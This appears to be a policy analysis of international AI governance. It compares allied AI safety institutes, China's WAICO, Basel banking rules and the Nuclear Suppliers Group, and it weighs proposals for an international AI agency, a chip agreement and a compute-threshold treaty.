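People who think a small group helps global agreement expect it to develop methods and rules that other countries later copy, since copying a tested method is easier than inventing one. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge makes a version of this argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He describes the AI summits as running on two tracks, a large one that includes China and builds a shared understanding of the risks, and a small one for American allies that produces more detailed agreements. He hopes that the summits and the institutes' network will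 eventually lead to a single international agency.

The opposing view is that outsiders resent rules they had no part in writing and build their own organisations instead. Political scientists call this competitive regime creation. Guey and colleagues use the idea to interpret WAICO, although they expect WAICO to coordinate more than compete. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz raises the related worry that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between them and everyone else.

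### What has spread beyond the allies?

The OECD's AI Principles are still the clearest example of an allied text entering a global one. They reached the G20 in only a month, probably because they required so little.

The institutes' testing methods have not spread as widely. There is no public sign that a UN body, a summit or WAICO has adopted any of them. The Paris Call gives the network a role, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

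Companies' safety frameworks have done better. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 that tied their precautions to what their models could do, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul commitments drew on all three. The Chinese start-up Zhipu AI signed the commitments alongside American companies, so an idea from a few Western developers reached a Chinese developer within about a year. This supports the view that others will copy a small group's methods, but in this case the group was made up of companies, and the allied governments mainly provided the occasion for the commitments.

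Computing thresholds have also spread across the divide between the allies and China. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A draft Chinese AI law also tied extra scrutiny to computing power, as Belfield notes. But the Chinese draft is not binding, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order.

Experts move between the layers more easily than rules do. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2025 edition the British institute published. The governments and organisations that nominated advisers for *International AI Safety Report 2026* include China and every member of the institutes' network except the United States (Bengio, 2026).

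Zeng Yi, who founded the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has a similar role on the Chinese side. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's work on AI safety in 2025 and 2026. He also contributed to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) with Lu Chuanying, another Chinese researcher, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and Claire Dennis, who advises a UN research centre. These contacts give Chinese and Western experts a shared understanding of the problem, but none makes China a member of the allied network.

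### Did exclusion lead China to found WAICO?

Exclusion from the institutes' network cannot explain why China began building its own institutions, because the network did not exist until 2024. Xi had already presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, WAICO's forerunner, in October 2023. Britain had also invited China to the Bletchley summit.

Earlier exclusions are a more plausible cause. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI defined it in 2020 by their shared democratic values. WAICO does not require its members to share those values, so it appeals to governments that would not meet such a requirement.

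But Guey and colleagues infer China's motives from the organisation's design, and a design that attracts excluded countries doesn't prove that China founded WAICO because it was excluded. They also cite research showing that China has long wanted to write international AI rules rather than follow other countries' rules. A government with that ambition might have founded WAICO even if it belonged to every Western-led group. China was already a World Bank member when it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, partly to gain more influence than existing lenders gave it.

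Chinese complaints also focus on chips. In its 2025 paper, the World Internet Conference lists the institutes' network and its joint testing among global efforts to make AI safer, but blames export controls for weakening countries' willingness to cooperate. This suggests that the paper's mostly Chinese contributors can accept allied testing and still object strongly to allied trade policy.

China's behaviour at the summits doesn't show a hardening division either. It did not endorse the Seoul texts in May 2024 but signed the Paris statement nine months later. WAICO's planned work doesn't include testing models, so it is not yet a practical rival to the institutes' network. China's exclusion has probably made it easier to win other countries' support for WAICO, but there is little evidence that China would have forgone WAICO if it had been included.

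### How banking rules spread

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is an example of a small group whose rules became global. In June 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt Bank while banks in New York were still waiting for dollars it owed them. The central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the committee later that year to help supervisors deal with such problems together.

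Its best-known rule began with two allies, the United States and Britain, which agreed in January 1987 on a common standard for the capital that banks must hold against losses. The standard threatened to put Japanese banks at a disadvantage in New York and London, so Japan had a strong reason to join the talks. By July 1988 the whole committee had agreed that a bank's capital should equal at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk.

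The accord had no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it or said they had. Their banks wanted to do business in the main financial centres, and investors used the 8% figure to judge whether a bank was sound. China, India and Brazil joined the committee only in 2009, after a financial crisis had discredited the founders' supervision and the G20 had called for broader membership. For about two decades, countries outside the committee followed rules they had not written and did not set up a rival committee.

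The partnership between the American and British AI institutes resembles the start of this story, but the later steps seem less likely to follow. Bank supervisors had a single number to agree on, but the AI institutes have no agreed measure of a safe model. Supervisors in New York and London could also keep a weak foreign bank out of their markets, and among the allies only the EU has a comparable power over frontier models. Most importantly, the US government wanted other countries to adopt its banking standard, partly to protect American banks from cheaper competition, but today it opposes global rules for AI.

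### How India stayed outside the nuclear suppliers' club

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a more mixed result. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. In 1992 the group decided that a buyer not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state must accept international inspection of all its nuclear sites.

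The group now has 48 members. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after they had accepted full inspections. India refused to accept them or to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It built reactors of its own design and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Exclusion later left India short of imported uranium, which slowed its reactors, but India did not change its policy.

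In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India an exemption that let members sell to it, largely because the United States wanted one. India applied for membership in 2016. The group admits members only by consensus, and China, which joined in 2004, has been the main opponent of India's admission. Expanding a club that works by consensus can therefore make further expansion harder, because each new member can block later applicants.

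Export controls on chips could encourage China to make what it cannot buy, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules encouraged India. Belfield acknowledges this risk, though in 2024 he expected Chinese self-sufficiency to be years if not decades away. In the short run, controls should have more effect on chips than on nuclear goods because fewer companies can supply them. Many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the nuclear goods the group controls has between 6 and 59.

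The comparison fails because the United States has never told China which safety measures would end the chip controls. Argentina knew what it had to do to join the suppliers' group, and inspectors could confirm that it had done so. The suppliers' group also included both superpowers from the start, so it was never limited to one side's allies.

### An agency, a chip agreement and an allied project

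Belfield proposes four institutions that would support each other. National laws would first require companies to notify their government before a very large training run and have the model tested before release. An International AI Agency would then turn those rules into common standards, monitor compliance and help countries share AI's benefits.

A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. If Brazil wanted chips for a large data centre, for example, it would have to pass the required laws and let the agency check them. If it later repealed the laws, it would lose access to the next generation of chips, and its existing ones would soon be out of date. The agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South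 Korea, because they control the supply. Chips might eventually contain a component that slows them down unless someone keeps renewing a digital certificate.

Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, and with companies, in data centres on American soil. Belfield thinks this would be less threatening to other countries than a purely American project, because several governments would find it harder than one to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack. The partners could also show rivals edited versions of their risk assessments. He rates the allied project above a company project or a single-nation project for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility.

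The weakest point is China's place in the plan. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of spying. He also rules out Chinese participation in the allied project. China would therefore have to accept assurances from the same governments that withheld chips from it. He replies that the chip agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the present controls don't. But China could use it only if the agency were willing to inspect and approve a non-member.

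Nuclear history gives China's likely objection some support. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Hatz reports research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On this account, the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing have no comparable understanding about AI.

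Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), his main model, began with limited safeguards for research and small power reactors and agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s. It now has 178 members. The World Internet Conference also recommends learning from the IAEA's combination of inspections and technical help, so experts on both sides at least admire the same institution. But American policy has moved away from Belfield's plan since 2024, because Washington has abolished the rule that offered better access to chips in return for safety and security measures.

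### A treaty that begins at a threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would include the United States and China from the start. Its main duties would apply only to models trained with computing power above a threshold, which AI safety institutes would choose and revise as training methods improved.

Suppose a Chinese company began a training run above the threshold. Public evaluators with access to the model's inner workings would test it at agreed points during development. If they decided the model posed an unacceptable risk, China's government would have to make sure the company paused. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing power their customers used.

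Choosing a compute threshold would be hard. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals for international agreements set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The lowest would have covered GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, while the highest would have covered GPT-4 but not GPT-3. A capability threshold would track the danger more closely, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

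The treaty's weakest point is the judgement that triggers a pause. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A bad result can also be ambiguous, since a model that answers biology questions well may still not help an amateur make a weapon. One researcher they cite suggests a randomised trial with non-experts, which would be more convincing but slow and hard to run.

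Rivalry makes this worse. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only models from its own country, so governments would have to accept each other's results. Washington would rely on a Chinese institute to stop a Chinese company, and Beijing would rely on an American one to stop OpenAI. A government that suspected that an institute had been too lenient could demand an inspection, but methods for checking computing use are still immature.

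Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others that would create the kind of market pressure that helped the Basel rules spread. An international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If both the United States and China joined, other governments would find it expensive to stay out. If only one joined, the restrictions could divide the world into two AI markets.

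### A Chinese seat in the testing network

Opening the network to new members would be much easier than writing a treaty. But it still has the same ten members as in August 2025, when *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) noted that Kenya was the only African one. That paper proposes a continent-wide institute, which would work on African risks and need access to advanced computing power. Admitting such an institute would give more countries a say in the network's methods without raising the problem of rivalry with China.

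China could join as a full member or start as an observer. An observer could attend technical meetings, comment on draft guidance and run tests on models that anyone can download. The network has already tested safeguards in Mandarin without a Chinese member, so Chinese evaluators would have something to contribute. Since the network publishes its guidance and has mostly tested downloadable models, an observer would not need to see anything secret.

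It isn't obvious which Chinese organisation would take the seat. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found no official Chinese safety institute, but five organisations that together did similar work. In February 2025, several Chinese organisations launched an association to represent the country in international discussions, but it is a coalition rather than a single testing body.

American opposition is the larger obstacle. Washington sees the network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence, so it would hardly welcome a Chinese observer. Members might also speak less freely about models' weaknesses if a rival were present. They could limit that risk by inviting Chinese evaluators to a single exercise on a downloadable model and keeping their other meetings closed.
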